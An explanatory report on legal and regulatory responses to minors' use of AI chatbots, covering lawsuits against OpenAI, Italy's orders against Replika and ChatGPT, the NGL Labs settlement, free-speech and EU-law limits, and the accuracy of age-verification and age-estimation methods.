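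If the states prove that the safety claims were false, the obvious remedies are penalties and an order to stop making those claims. The allegations about manipulation and data could support changes to the product. None of these outcomes would require OpenAI to close minors' accounts. A state seeking that would need the same additional evidence as Florida.

Oregon's suit of 17 November is more closely tied to OpenAI's recent promises to parents. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports the state's claims that OpenAI often fails to confirm parental consent for users under 18 and that teenagers can easily bypass the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens. The state also alleges that parents received no alerts when young users asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Two independent groups reported much the same failure that autumn, so Oregon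 can compare a specific promise with recent test results.

The state wants stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion, and OPB mentions no request to exclude minors. OPB describes the money as damages. The amount equals exactly 81,400 violations at $25,000 each, the most Oregon law allows for a wilful violation, so the state may have calculated it that way. Attorney General Dan Rayfield said no particular incident in Oregon had prompted the suit. The state can still bring a deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told Oregon's parents, but without such an incident, an emergency order to exclude minors would have been harder to justify.

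One difference between the Oregon and Florida cases is that Florida's is riskier for the state. Oregon can win by showing that the alerts don't work, and OpenAI would then have to fix them. Florida could prove the same facts, and a judge could still reject the exclusion as too broad.

### Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has shut two chatbots out of Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets a national authority temporarily stop a company from processing personal data. A chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so the authority could in effect close the whole service.

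The Garante issued its first order on 2 February 2023 against Luka, the American company that owns Replika. Luka said it excluded minors, but registration required only a name, an email address and a gender. The Garante found that the app did nothing even when a user said they were a child, and that some of its replies were unsuitable for minors. It also concluded that Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal basis for using children's data, because minors cannot make such a contract under Italian law. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

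In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the order if Luka met certain conditions. Luka had to put an age gate on its registration pages and prevent children it had rejected from trying again with a different birth date. In April 2025, more than two years after the original order, the Garante fined the company €5 million and found that the age checks it had put in place were still deficient.

The Garante's order against ChatGPT followed on 30 March 2023. The authority was concerned that OpenAI did not check whether users met its minimum age, and that a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details on 20 March. It also questioned OpenAI's legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy for adults as well as children.

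On 11 April the authority listed what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month to have the order lifted. The company had to explain its use of data, let people object to it, and ask users' ages at registration. It also had to submit a plan for verifying ages by 31 May and put it into effect by 30 September. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, 29 days after the order. Returning users had to confirm that they were 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent, and new users had to give a birth date.

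Access returned quickly because the conditions were specific and OpenAI could meet most of them with new notices, forms and settings. This limited what the order achieved for children, since a 12-year-old could still get access by lying about their age. OpenAI did not have to introduce the stronger age checks until after access had returned, when the authority had less power to insist on them.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI over the data breach, its training data and the missing age checks. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. The emergency order had changed the product within a month, which shows that a regulator can get changes quickly even if its fine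 is later overturned.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, would find it harder to repeat its 2023 ChatGPT order today. OpenAI had no European headquarters then, so any national authority could act against it. OpenAI has since set one up in Dublin, which makes Ireland's regulator the lead authority under the GDPR. The Garante could still act alone in an emergency, but normally for no more than three months.

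### The NGL Labs order

NGL is an app for receiving anonymous messages from friends. In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Los Angeles District Attorney accused its maker, NGL Labs, and its two founders of marketing it to children and teenagers despite knowing about bullying on the app. They alleged that the company's claim to filter out harmful messages with "world class AI content moderation" was false. They also alleged that the company sent users fake messages that appeared to come from people they knew, then charged up to $9.99 a week for hints about who had written them.

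The defendants settled on the day the case became public. They agreed to pay $5 million, to stop misrepresenting what their moderation could do, and to stop offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18. The company had to ask users' ages without hinting at which answer would let them in, and turn away anyone who gave an age below 18. It also had to delete data it had collected from children under 13 unless a parent agreed to let it keep the data. The commission said this was the first time it had banned a company from serving minors in this way.

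The NGL case is the closest American precedent for the order Florida wants, because it involved allegedly false claims about an AI safeguard and ended with the exclusion of minors. It doesn't show that a court would order a company to exclude minors over its objections. NGL agreed to the terms, so no judge had to decide whether the allegations were true or whether a lesser remedy would have been enough.

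Unlike ChatGPT, NGL's anonymous messaging app had little educational value, and the alleged fake messages were part of how the company made money. Even so, Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who later chaired the agency, wrote separately that marketing an anonymous messaging app to teenagers isn't always illegal. A company whose service millions of pupils use for homework would have a much stronger argument than NGL against a total ban.

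Like Italy's conditions for ChatGPT, the NGL order relied on users to give their real age. A 14-year-old who entered an adult's birth date could keep using the app while the company complied with that part of the order. An attorney general who copied the order for a chatbot should therefore specify how well the age check has to work, not just require one.

The commission has since turned to companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's maker, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from users' engagement. The orders are part of a study and do not allege that any company broke the law. But the companies must answer, so the commission can obtain internal test results that outside auditors never see. If a company's answers contradicted what it had told parents, the commission could use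 them to start a case like the one against NGL.

### Choosing between an emergency order, an injunction and a settlement

| | Emergency regulatory order | Temporary injunction | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Florida and ChatGPT, 2026 | NGL Labs, 2024 |
| Speed | Service closed within about a day | No apparent ruling after nine weeks | Immediate once agreed, but only after an investigation and negotiations |
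| Proof needed | The authority's own preliminary findings | Evidence that persuades a judge on each part of the test | None in court, but enough to make the company settle |
| Reach | Everyone in the country, including adults | The defendant's users in one state | Whatever the parties agree, often nationwide |
| Durability | Weeks or months, until the company meets the conditions | Until the trial ends or a court changes it | Usually years |

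Unlike Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, the Federal Trade Commission normally has to ask a court to stop a company while a case continues, and state attorneys general usually have to do the same. This makes American officials slower, but it gives the company a chance to point out errors before teenagers lose access. The Garante acted before hearing from OpenAI, and Italian adults spent four weeks without ChatGPT, partly because it had no age check.

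Speed matters most when a chatbot is doing something plainly dangerous and the remedy is easy to describe, such as switching off a character that encourages suicide. It matters less for a harm that builds up over years, such as getting less practice at making friends. No judge could resolve a dispute over that kind of harm at a preliminary hearing, and a legislature is better placed to deal with it.

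An order that covers one state can change a product everywhere, because a company may not want to run a separate version for that state. But OpenAI could instead block minors in Florida, as it once blocked users in Italy, and leave the alerts unchanged for teenagers in Georgia. Luka restricted erotic role-play for users worldwide in the same month as the Italian order against Replika, though it isn't clear that the order was the reason.

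Restrictions agreed in a settlement last longest and cost the state least to enforce. A company that breaks a Federal Trade Commission order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation, whereas a first deceptive claim often brings no federal fine. The parties can also agree on details that a judge would hesitate to impose, such as monthly tests by an outside auditor. But the company has to consent. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and stop serving minors to end its case, while OpenAI has far more young users and can afford to litigate for years.

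OpenAI would probably be more willing to accept a settlement that let teenagers keep using ChatGPT as long as the company met a fixed standard for crisis alerts, and automatically excluded them if it didn't. Florida would get less than it asked for in September, but it would no longer have to persuade a judge to bar every minor in the state from ChatGPT before a trial.

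## Free speech, privacy and other legal limits

A settlement would also let Florida avoid a constitutional dispute. Before barring minors from ChatGPT, a judge would have to decide whether the First Amendment allows the order. Because the amendment restricts only governments, Character.AI could close its chats to minors without raising a free-speech question, but a court or legislature that ordered the same closure would have to justify it.

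### What an American court asks

Judges first ask whether a restriction affects speech, and then whether it depends on what the speech is about. The federal appeals judge Branch (2025) sets out the tests in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*. A law that applies to speech because of its topic or message must pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The government has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and fits that interest closely. A content-neutral law faces only intermediate scrutiny, and survives if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

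A chatbot law can contain both content-neutral and content-based rules. Adam's Law in California switches off push notifications for children regardless of what they contain, a rule that looks content-neutral. It also requires companies to prevent chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, which depends on what the chatbot writes. A judge could uphold the first rule and block the second. New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions look even more like content-based rules.

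Minors have free-speech rights, including a right to receive speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. States may keep sexual material from children if it is obscene for their age, but the Court refused to create a similar exception for violence. California relied on studies that found a correlation between violent games and aggression, but the Court wanted evidence that the games caused harm. It also objected that the state had not restricted other violent entertainment.

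Most of the evidence on companion chatbots and loneliness has the same weakness, so a state defending a ban would do better to argue that a chatbot isn't much like a game, because it responds to one particular child and can get her to share secrets. The state could then compare sexual advances from a chatbot to advances from an adult. That argument is persuasive for the conduct in the ParentsTogether audit, but it doesn't cover nonsexual role-play, such as a chatbot playing an innkeeper.

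### Age checks and the Texas pornography case

A restriction on minors also burdens adults, who have to show their age to use the service. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that a federal law meant to keep minors from seeing sexual material online was probably unconstitutional because of its burden on adults. In June 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*). The Texas law covers commercial websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, according to Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld*.

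The Supreme Court recognized that a state age-verification law burdened adults but applied a less demanding test than it had in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). The Court reasoned that the law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. According to a Federalist Society summary, the dissenting justices thought the burden was direct and depended on content, and they wanted the Court to apply strict scrutiny.

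States will cite *Paxton* in defence of age checks for chatbots. Perkins Coie's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* discusses what the decision could mean for websites that aren't pornographic. An adult who shows a passport to a companion app gives up about as much privacy as one who shows it to a pornography site, and is probably less embarrassed. If a state has a good reason to keep minors off a product, an age check is only the means of doing it. Some companion apps also produce explicit role-play, which a state could treat much as it treats pornography.

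The opposite argument is that *Paxton* did not authorize states to restrict minors' protected speech directly. As FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* notes, the ruling concerned material that is obscene for minors, which they have no right to see. A law that also keeps them from reading about algebra, contraception or a shooting in a fantasy story directly restricts speech they have a right to read. The Texas law's one-third threshold is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because it writes on request and has no fixed set of pages to measure.

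The second argument is much stronger for a general-purpose chatbot. *Paxton* gives good support for an age check on sexual role-play, but little for requiring one before a student can ask for help with an essay.

### What the Garcia ruling decided

American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies count as speech, though many reports say that one court has. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI to continue. *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, says she ruled that an AI model's output is not protected speech. Courthouse News reported her as saying that large language models "are not speech".

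Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report on The Free Speech Center's website. Character.AI had compared its product to other protected media, but she faulted it for not explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". A better argument, or evidence about how people at the company shape the replies, might have changed her mind.

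The ruling also came before any trial, at a stage when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), the claims for wrongful death and deceptive practices went ahead, but Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The parties settled before any higher court could review it.

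Conway also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", a part of the order that reports tend to leave out. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds the combination of the two rulings odd. But a listener's right may not depend on the speaker having one. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. A 16-year-old could make a similar claim to a chatbot's answers, even if no person wrote them.

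AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticizes the ruling for leaving open the possibility that chatbots' words aren't speech. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns that without protection for chatbot output, a government could dictate what chatbots tell people about gender or marriage. That risk is a strong reason to treat chatbot output as speech in a case about a ban, but a weaker reason to block a suit over one child's death, since people can already sue over some kinds of harmful speech, such as fraud and defamation.

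### Florida's HB 3

Florida's HB 3, a 2024 law on social media, shows how much depends on the way legislators define what they restrict. It requires some platforms to refuse accounts to children under 14 and to get a parent's consent for 14- and 15-year-olds. A platform comes under the law only if it meets four conditions:

- Users can upload content or see what other users post or do.
- At least 10% of its daily users under 16 spend an average of two hours a day or more on it.
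- Its algorithms use data about users to select content for them.
- It has at least one listed "addictive" feature, such as infinite scrolling, autoplay or push notifications.

Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sued to stop HB 3. In June 2025 the trial judge, Mark Walker, issued a preliminary injunction and called the law an extraordinarily blunt instrument. It is blunt because a 13-year-old loses her whole account, including sports news and messages from friends, when the state could have required the platform to switch off autoplay for her instead.

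That November, an appeals panel voted two to one to let Florida enforce the law during the appeal. Branch, who wrote the order, agreed with Walker that HB 3 does more than regulate contracts with children, as Florida had argued, because it controls who may speak on a platform. She also agreed that it burdens adults' speech. But she found it content-neutral, since none of its four conditions mentions a topic, and thought it probably passed intermediate scrutiny, partly because children could still use platforms without the listed features.

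Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented. MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions* quotes her view that the law "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all" online. TechFreedom, a think tank that supported the challenge, argued that the strong effects of speech are part of speech and do not justify regulating it.

On 14 October 2026 a different panel of the same court unanimously threw out Walker's injunction, so Florida can now enforce the law. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected by HB3," as quoted in The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026) reports that the case will return to the federal court in Tallahassee, where the state could still lose.

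A legislature could write a chatbot law the same way, by listing features such as push notifications and measuring how long children use them. But the GUARD Act's definition of a companion depends partly on emotional conversations, and opponents would call that a rule about content. The government could reply that it is regulating a way of interacting, whatever the subject, and a court could reasonably accept either view. A law aimed at the most worrying conversations may therefore face a harder legal test than one that closes an entire service because of its design.

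### Other rulings in 2026

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on a law restricting minors' use of chatbots. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the first challenge may come soon. Judges deciding it will have a confusing set of social media rulings to consult.

Some of those rulings went against the states. In February a federal judge temporarily blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for under-16s (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). The time limits in California's Adam's Law will probably face a similar challenge. In June a judge in Nebraska blocked requirements for age verification and parental consent but left in place a dashboard for parents to monitor their children's accounts (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*).

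Other states have won in court. In June, a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's social media restrictions on minors. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, see the ruling as extending *Paxton* beyond pornography. NetChoice asked the court to reconsider what it called an "egregiously wrong" decision (MediaPost's *NetChoice Seeks New Hearing On Ohio Social Media Law* (2026)). In August, a judge refused to block California's limits on personalized feeds for minors, reasoning that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not speech (Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026)). That reasoning doesn't fit chatbots well because they compose new sentences, but a state might use it to defend limits on notifications.

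Georgia won its case, a day after Florida did, because NetChoice provided too little evidence. Georgia's law requires platforms to verify ages and get a parent's consent for users under 16. NetChoice wanted the whole law struck down, so it had to show that a substantial share of the law's applications were unconstitutional. It hadn't given the court a full list of its own members that the law covered, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). Anyone who wants New York's entire chatbot law struck down may have to meet the same standard, which would require evidence about homework assistants and game characters as well as ChatGPT.

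The closest ruling on AI output concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. xAI sued days before the ban took effect in August. A federal judge refused to block it and said the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favour, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticizes the judge for counting xAI's delay of almost three months against the company. The people pictured are victims who never used the product, so the case is a poor guide to a ban on conversations that teenagers choose to have.

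### A pause for one company

Florida's proposed order against OpenAI would be temporary, cover one company, and rest partly on OpenAI's false claims to parents. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, so a judge could forbid those claims with little constitutional risk. Excluding minors is harder to defend, because it would penalize OpenAI for what it told parents by denying teenagers accurate answers about subjects such as algebra.

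Two Supreme Court cases about public nuisance, one of Florida's legal theories, suggest which restrictions the First Amendment allows. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court held that the First Amendment didn't stop New York from closing an adult bookshop where investigators had found prostitution, since the reason for the closure had nothing to do with books. In *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980), the Court rejected a Texas law that let judges bar a cinema from showing future films because it had shown obscene ones. Florida's complaint that OpenAI collects young children's data resembles the bookshop case. Its complaint about dangerous replies is closer to the cinema case, since a ban would also block replies that nobody has found unlawful.

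The short duration helps Florida less than one might expect, because American courts treat even a brief loss of free-speech rights as a serious injury. Courts also require that a content-neutral injunction burden no more speech than necessary, which is a stricter standard than the one for content-neutral statutes, which fail only if they burden substantially more speech than necessary.

Unlike a general ban, a pause would let teenagers use other chatbots in the meantime. The state could also rely on test results for the product in question, whereas a legislature banning all companion chatbots would have to rely on general worries about friendship. Judges are suspicious of laws that single out one speaker, but a proven violation is a good reason to single out a company. A pause on sexual or romantic role-play at a company that had promised to block it would therefore have a better chance in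 court than a ban on all companion chatbots. A pause on all of ChatGPT over missing parental alerts would probably fail, since a judge could order OpenAI to repair the alerts.

Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's suit to draw lawmakers' attention to problems they might prohibit by statute, even if the state loses.

### Federal override of state rules

A state restriction that respects free speech can still fail if federal law overrides it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protection is a poor fit for a chatbot's maker, because its own model writes the replies, though Character.AI could argue that users wrote the characters. In the Georgia case, the appeals court added that Section 230 doesn't cover a platform's own conduct, such as targeting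 advertisements at minors.

COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, overrides state rules that are inconsistent with it. A federal appeals court in California held in *Jones v. Google* (2022) that a state-law claim is consistent with COPPA if it targets conduct that COPPA also forbids. That reasoning would support Florida's claim about data from children under 13, but Florida's courts don't have to adopt it.

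Congress could override state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump signed an executive order that December. The order can't cancel state laws by itself, but it tells the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. Its exception for child safety limits what the advisers may ask Congress to override, but doesn't restrict the Justice Department's lawsuits. The department could therefore still challenge state chatbot laws, although Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026) suggests that the exception protects them from federal challenge.

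### Data protection and proportionality in Europe

European courts put less weight on whether a rule concerns content. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression, privacy, and children's right to protection and care. A government that limits one of these rights must act under a clear law and show that the limit is proportionate. This means that the limit helps achieve a legitimate aim, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the benefit justifies the burden on the people affected. Closing a single chatbot character that encourages self-harm would easily pass this test, but barring 17-year-olds from every chatbot would be hard to defend when a government could require safer settings instead.

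The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, sets 16 as the age at which children can consent to an online service's use of their data, and lets countries lower it to 13. This rule applies only when the company relies on consent as its legal basis, so it isn't a minimum age for using the service. The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more data than they need. A government that made every user upload a passport would therefore have to explain why a less intrusive check wasn't good enough.

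EU law can also make it easier for a country such as France to act against one company's chatbot than to pass a national ban. Online services are regulated mainly by the country where they have their European base, which for OpenAI is Ireland. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case that Google, Meta and TikTok brought against Austria's media regulator, that a country can't impose general rules on a whole category of online services based elsewhere in the Union. A country may act against a particular service that seriously endangers minors, but the measure must be proportionate and, except in urgent cases, the country must first ask the service's home country to act. A ban covering every company would be legally safer if the EU passed it.

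### The Convention on the Rights of the Child

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child binds every UN member except the United States, which signed it in 1995 but never ratified it. Both sides of the argument over chatbots can cite it. Articles 19 and 34 require governments to protect children from abuse and sexual exploitation. Article 13 gives children the right to seek and receive information of all kinds, and Article 31 the right to play. The teenagers who wrote adventure stories on Character.AI were arguably exercising both rights.

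Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, but this doesn't let officials ignore the child's other rights whenever they see a danger. In its 2021 guidance on the digital environment, the UN committee that monitors the convention told governments to consider both access to information and protection from harm when deciding what is in children's best interests. Under this approach, a government could restrict a chatbot that sends sexual messages to 13-year-olds, but it would need a further reason to stop them from asking the same chatbot about puberty.

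Article 12 gives children the right to express their views on matters that affect them and to have those views given weight according to their age and maturity. Amnesty International's complaint that governments are deciding on bans with almost no input from children is therefore a legal objection as well as a practical one. Article 5 also requires governments to respect parents' guidance in line with the child's "evolving capacities". A rule that excludes 9-year-olds and 17-year-olds on the same terms, whatever their parents think, is hard to reconcile with that requirement because their capacities differ greatly.

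## Checking users' ages

A law that sets different rules for 9-year-olds and 17-year-olds works only if chatbot companies can tell them apart. *Age assurance* is any method of finding out a user's age or age range. *Age verification* relies on a document or a trusted record, while *age estimation* infers age from a face, a voice or behaviour. No method is accurate for every user, and errors are most common among people within a few years of the age limit.

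### Birth dates, documents and reusable proofs

Asking for an age or birth date requires the least data of any age check but is the easiest to get past. ChatGPT still accepted an unproven age in autumn 2026, when testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* opened accounts as 19-year-olds and never had to prove their age. A declared age is more reliable when it puts the user at a disadvantage. Few adults pretend to be 13, so a company can apply its protections to everyone who claims to be a minor without affecting many adults.

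A document check compares a confirmed date of birth with today's date. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part C*, one volume of a study funded by the Australian government, rates this as a high-assurance method. The user photographs a passport or driving licence and often takes a live selfie, so that software can compare the two faces. The company or its contractor then holds the user's name, birth date and photograph, at least briefly. The face comparison should stop a child who borrows a licence, but an older sibling can complete the check and hand over the account. Document checks also work better for proving that someone is 18 than that someone is 16, because many younger teenagers have no photo identification. This is a problem for Adam's Law in California, which changes some of its rules at 16.

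With a reusable proof, an issuer such as a government or an age-check company checks a person's age once and puts a digitally signed token on their phone. When a chatbot service asks whether the user is over 18, the phone sends a yes or no without revealing a name or birth date. In a good design, the issuer doesn't learn which services asked. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* describes two working versions. Yoti, a British age-check company, offers single-use and reusable tokens. One Click Group ties encrypted tokens to one device and uses face recognition to confirm who is holding it. Without such a check, an adult could lend a child the phone with the proof on it.

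A token is only as reliable as the age check used to issue it. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which ran the Australian trial, concludes in *Part D* (2025) that a face estimate is not a suitable basis for a digital credential, because it is a probability and not a fixed fact. Adults without documents may therefore be unable to get a token.

### Estimating age from a face

Facial estimation software learns from photographs of people whose ages are known. It then estimates a person's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure in a selfie, without needing to know who the person is. Most systems in the Australian trial kept no image afterwards. The best ones were wrong by an average of 1.3 to 1.5 years, which is too much to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that the trial described a "grey zone" of two to three years on either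 side of an age limit, and that the systems consistently did badly at the 13+ limit, the minimum age for ChatGPT.

Companies can reduce the number of minors who get through by adding a buffer. Under a rule known as Challenge-25, the software accepts only people who appear to be at least 25, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. The US standards institute NIST tests how well this works. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used about eleven million official photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. Its August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. The table shows how often three of them estimated people of each age to be 25 or older in photographs from immigration offices. Of the three, Idemia's newest algorithm had the lowest rate for 17-year-olds and Hangzhuo AIlu's had the highest.

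| Developer | Age 14 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Yoti | 1.0% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 24.6% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

If the age limit is 18, the figures for ages 14 and 17 are the shares of minors whom the check would wrongly let in. Idemia's algorithm would admit about one 17-year-old in 50. But it would send 97% of 18-year-olds and 90% of 20-year-olds to another check, so most young adults would still need a document. Raising the threshold to 28 would let in fewer minors but require even more adults to show a document.

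The technology is still improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that Dermalog had the lowest Challenge-25 error rate, 1.7%, as of May 2026. In the Australian trial, most systems had a true positive rate of at least 92% at the 18+ limit when the estimated age was 19 or more. A true positive rate is normally the share of adults who pass, so this figure doesn't show how many 17-year-olds also pass.

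Teenagers at home will probably get past these systems more often than NIST's figures suggest. Hanaoka and colleagues found more errors with webcam photographs from border crossings than with standardized photographs, and they did not test disguises, cosmetics or deliberate deception. In 2025, users in Britain got past Discord's face check by showing it a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. Companies can ask users to move or turn their heads, but a good fake video may show the same movements.

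### Estimating age from a voice

Young children tend to talk to AI products instead of typing, so a company might try to judge their age from speech. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues tested this in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (November 2026). They gave recordings of 278 American children, all under 13, to three general-purpose AI models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. They asked each model whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was.

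The models wrongly classified children as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their answers, depending on the model and the type of recording. Only three of the 12 combinations of model and recording type stayed within the 5% limit the team had set. On one set of recordings, answering "7" for every child would have produced a smaller average error in years than Gemini's. Results were worse with transcripts, and many voice products turn speech into text before a model processes it. Gemini and GPT-4o each classified more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds as over 13 from their words alone.

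A service that allows unlimited attempts at an age check will let in far more children than the check's error rate suggests. On recordings with background noise, Gemini was wrong in 6.1% of its answers, but it judged each child 27 times, and 68% of the children passed as over 13 at least once.

Commercial age checks use purpose-built software, which can sort children's voices more accurately, so these percentages don't apply to them. The three hidden failures that the team ran into are more widely relevant, because similar faults could occur in any automated check:

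- **Corrupted recordings.** A fault in Google's software library scrambled the audio before it reached Gemini. The model still gave confident answers. It put the average age of the 5- to 10-year-olds at 36.8 and described their mature adult voices. After an update, its estimate for one 7-year-old fell from 48 to 7.
- **A replaced model.** OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview during the study. Its successor refused to say whether any child was over 13 or over 18, in 924 attempts at each question, so earlier test results no longer applied.
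- **Contradictory answers.** In 3.2% of cases a model said that a speaker was over 18 but not over 13. On one set of recordings Nemotron classified children as over 13 in 39.5% of its answers, but gave an age above 13 in only 8.9% of its estimates.

None of these faults produced an error message, so a company could have run a useless age check for months without knowing. Stewart and colleagues recommend testing the whole chain from the microphone to the decision, because testing the model alone would have missed the scrambled audio.

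A company also has to decide how to treat a user when the software gives no answer. It can treat the user as a child (*fail-safe*) or as an adult (*fail-open*). On six-second clips of 8- to 11-year-olds, GPT-4o was wrong in 42.5% of the answers it gave. Counting its refusals as "child" lowers the error rate to 14.7%, and counting them as "adult" raises it to 80.1%. A company that publishes a low error rate should therefore say how it counted refusals.

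### How OpenAI predicts age

ChatGPT estimates age mainly from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) lists the signals as the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. Other companies can use similar evidence. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part E* mentions school year, past transactions, email metadata and electoral enrolment.

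Estimating age from how people use a chatbot requires no action from most users, but the company must keep analysing everyone's habits, including those of adults who may not know about it. A teenager could try to avoid topics that reveal their age, though keeping that up for months would be hard. A teacher who spends her evenings on middle-school worksheets might be mistaken for a pupil.

If the system predicts that a user is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens rather than closing it, and sends an email. An adult can reverse the decision through Persona, an identity-checking service, with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age estimate. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it. This benefits adults who dislike the monitoring,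 but a child using a parent's verified account would probably stay in the adult version whatever they wrote.

OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident of a user's age or has incomplete information. Common Sense Media's results are hard to reconcile with this. Over seven days, testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, then wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

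Several accounts are too few to calculate a miss rate, and OpenAI's system may need more than a week of activity to make a prediction. But when the user of a new account claims to be 13, there is clear reason to doubt that they are an adult, and a fail-safe system would have switched the account to teen mode. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026), who writes for the institute that ran the test, argues that OpenAI should either identify teenagers much faster or check ages before giving access. A simpler first step would be to switch any account whose user states an age under 18 and let adults who were joking appeal.

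The only published figure for how often ChatGPT's age-detection system misses minors comes from a leak. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults at times, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week. The figure alarmed people inside OpenAI because the company was planning an adult mode with erotic content, which it later delayed, according to Sherwood News. The system may have improved since then. In August 2026, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media complained in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI had not published the share of teenagers the system misses or the share of adults it wrongly flags. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who considered the appeal process an invasion of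 privacy.

### What the error rates mean for a million users

An error rate that looks small can affect many people. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors. A check that catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would miss 10,000 minors. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people it flagged would be adults.

The company could make the check stricter, so that it catches 97% of minors but wrongly flags 15% of adults. It would then miss only 3,000 minors but flag 135,000 adults. For each extra minor it caught, it would wrongly flag about 13 more adults.

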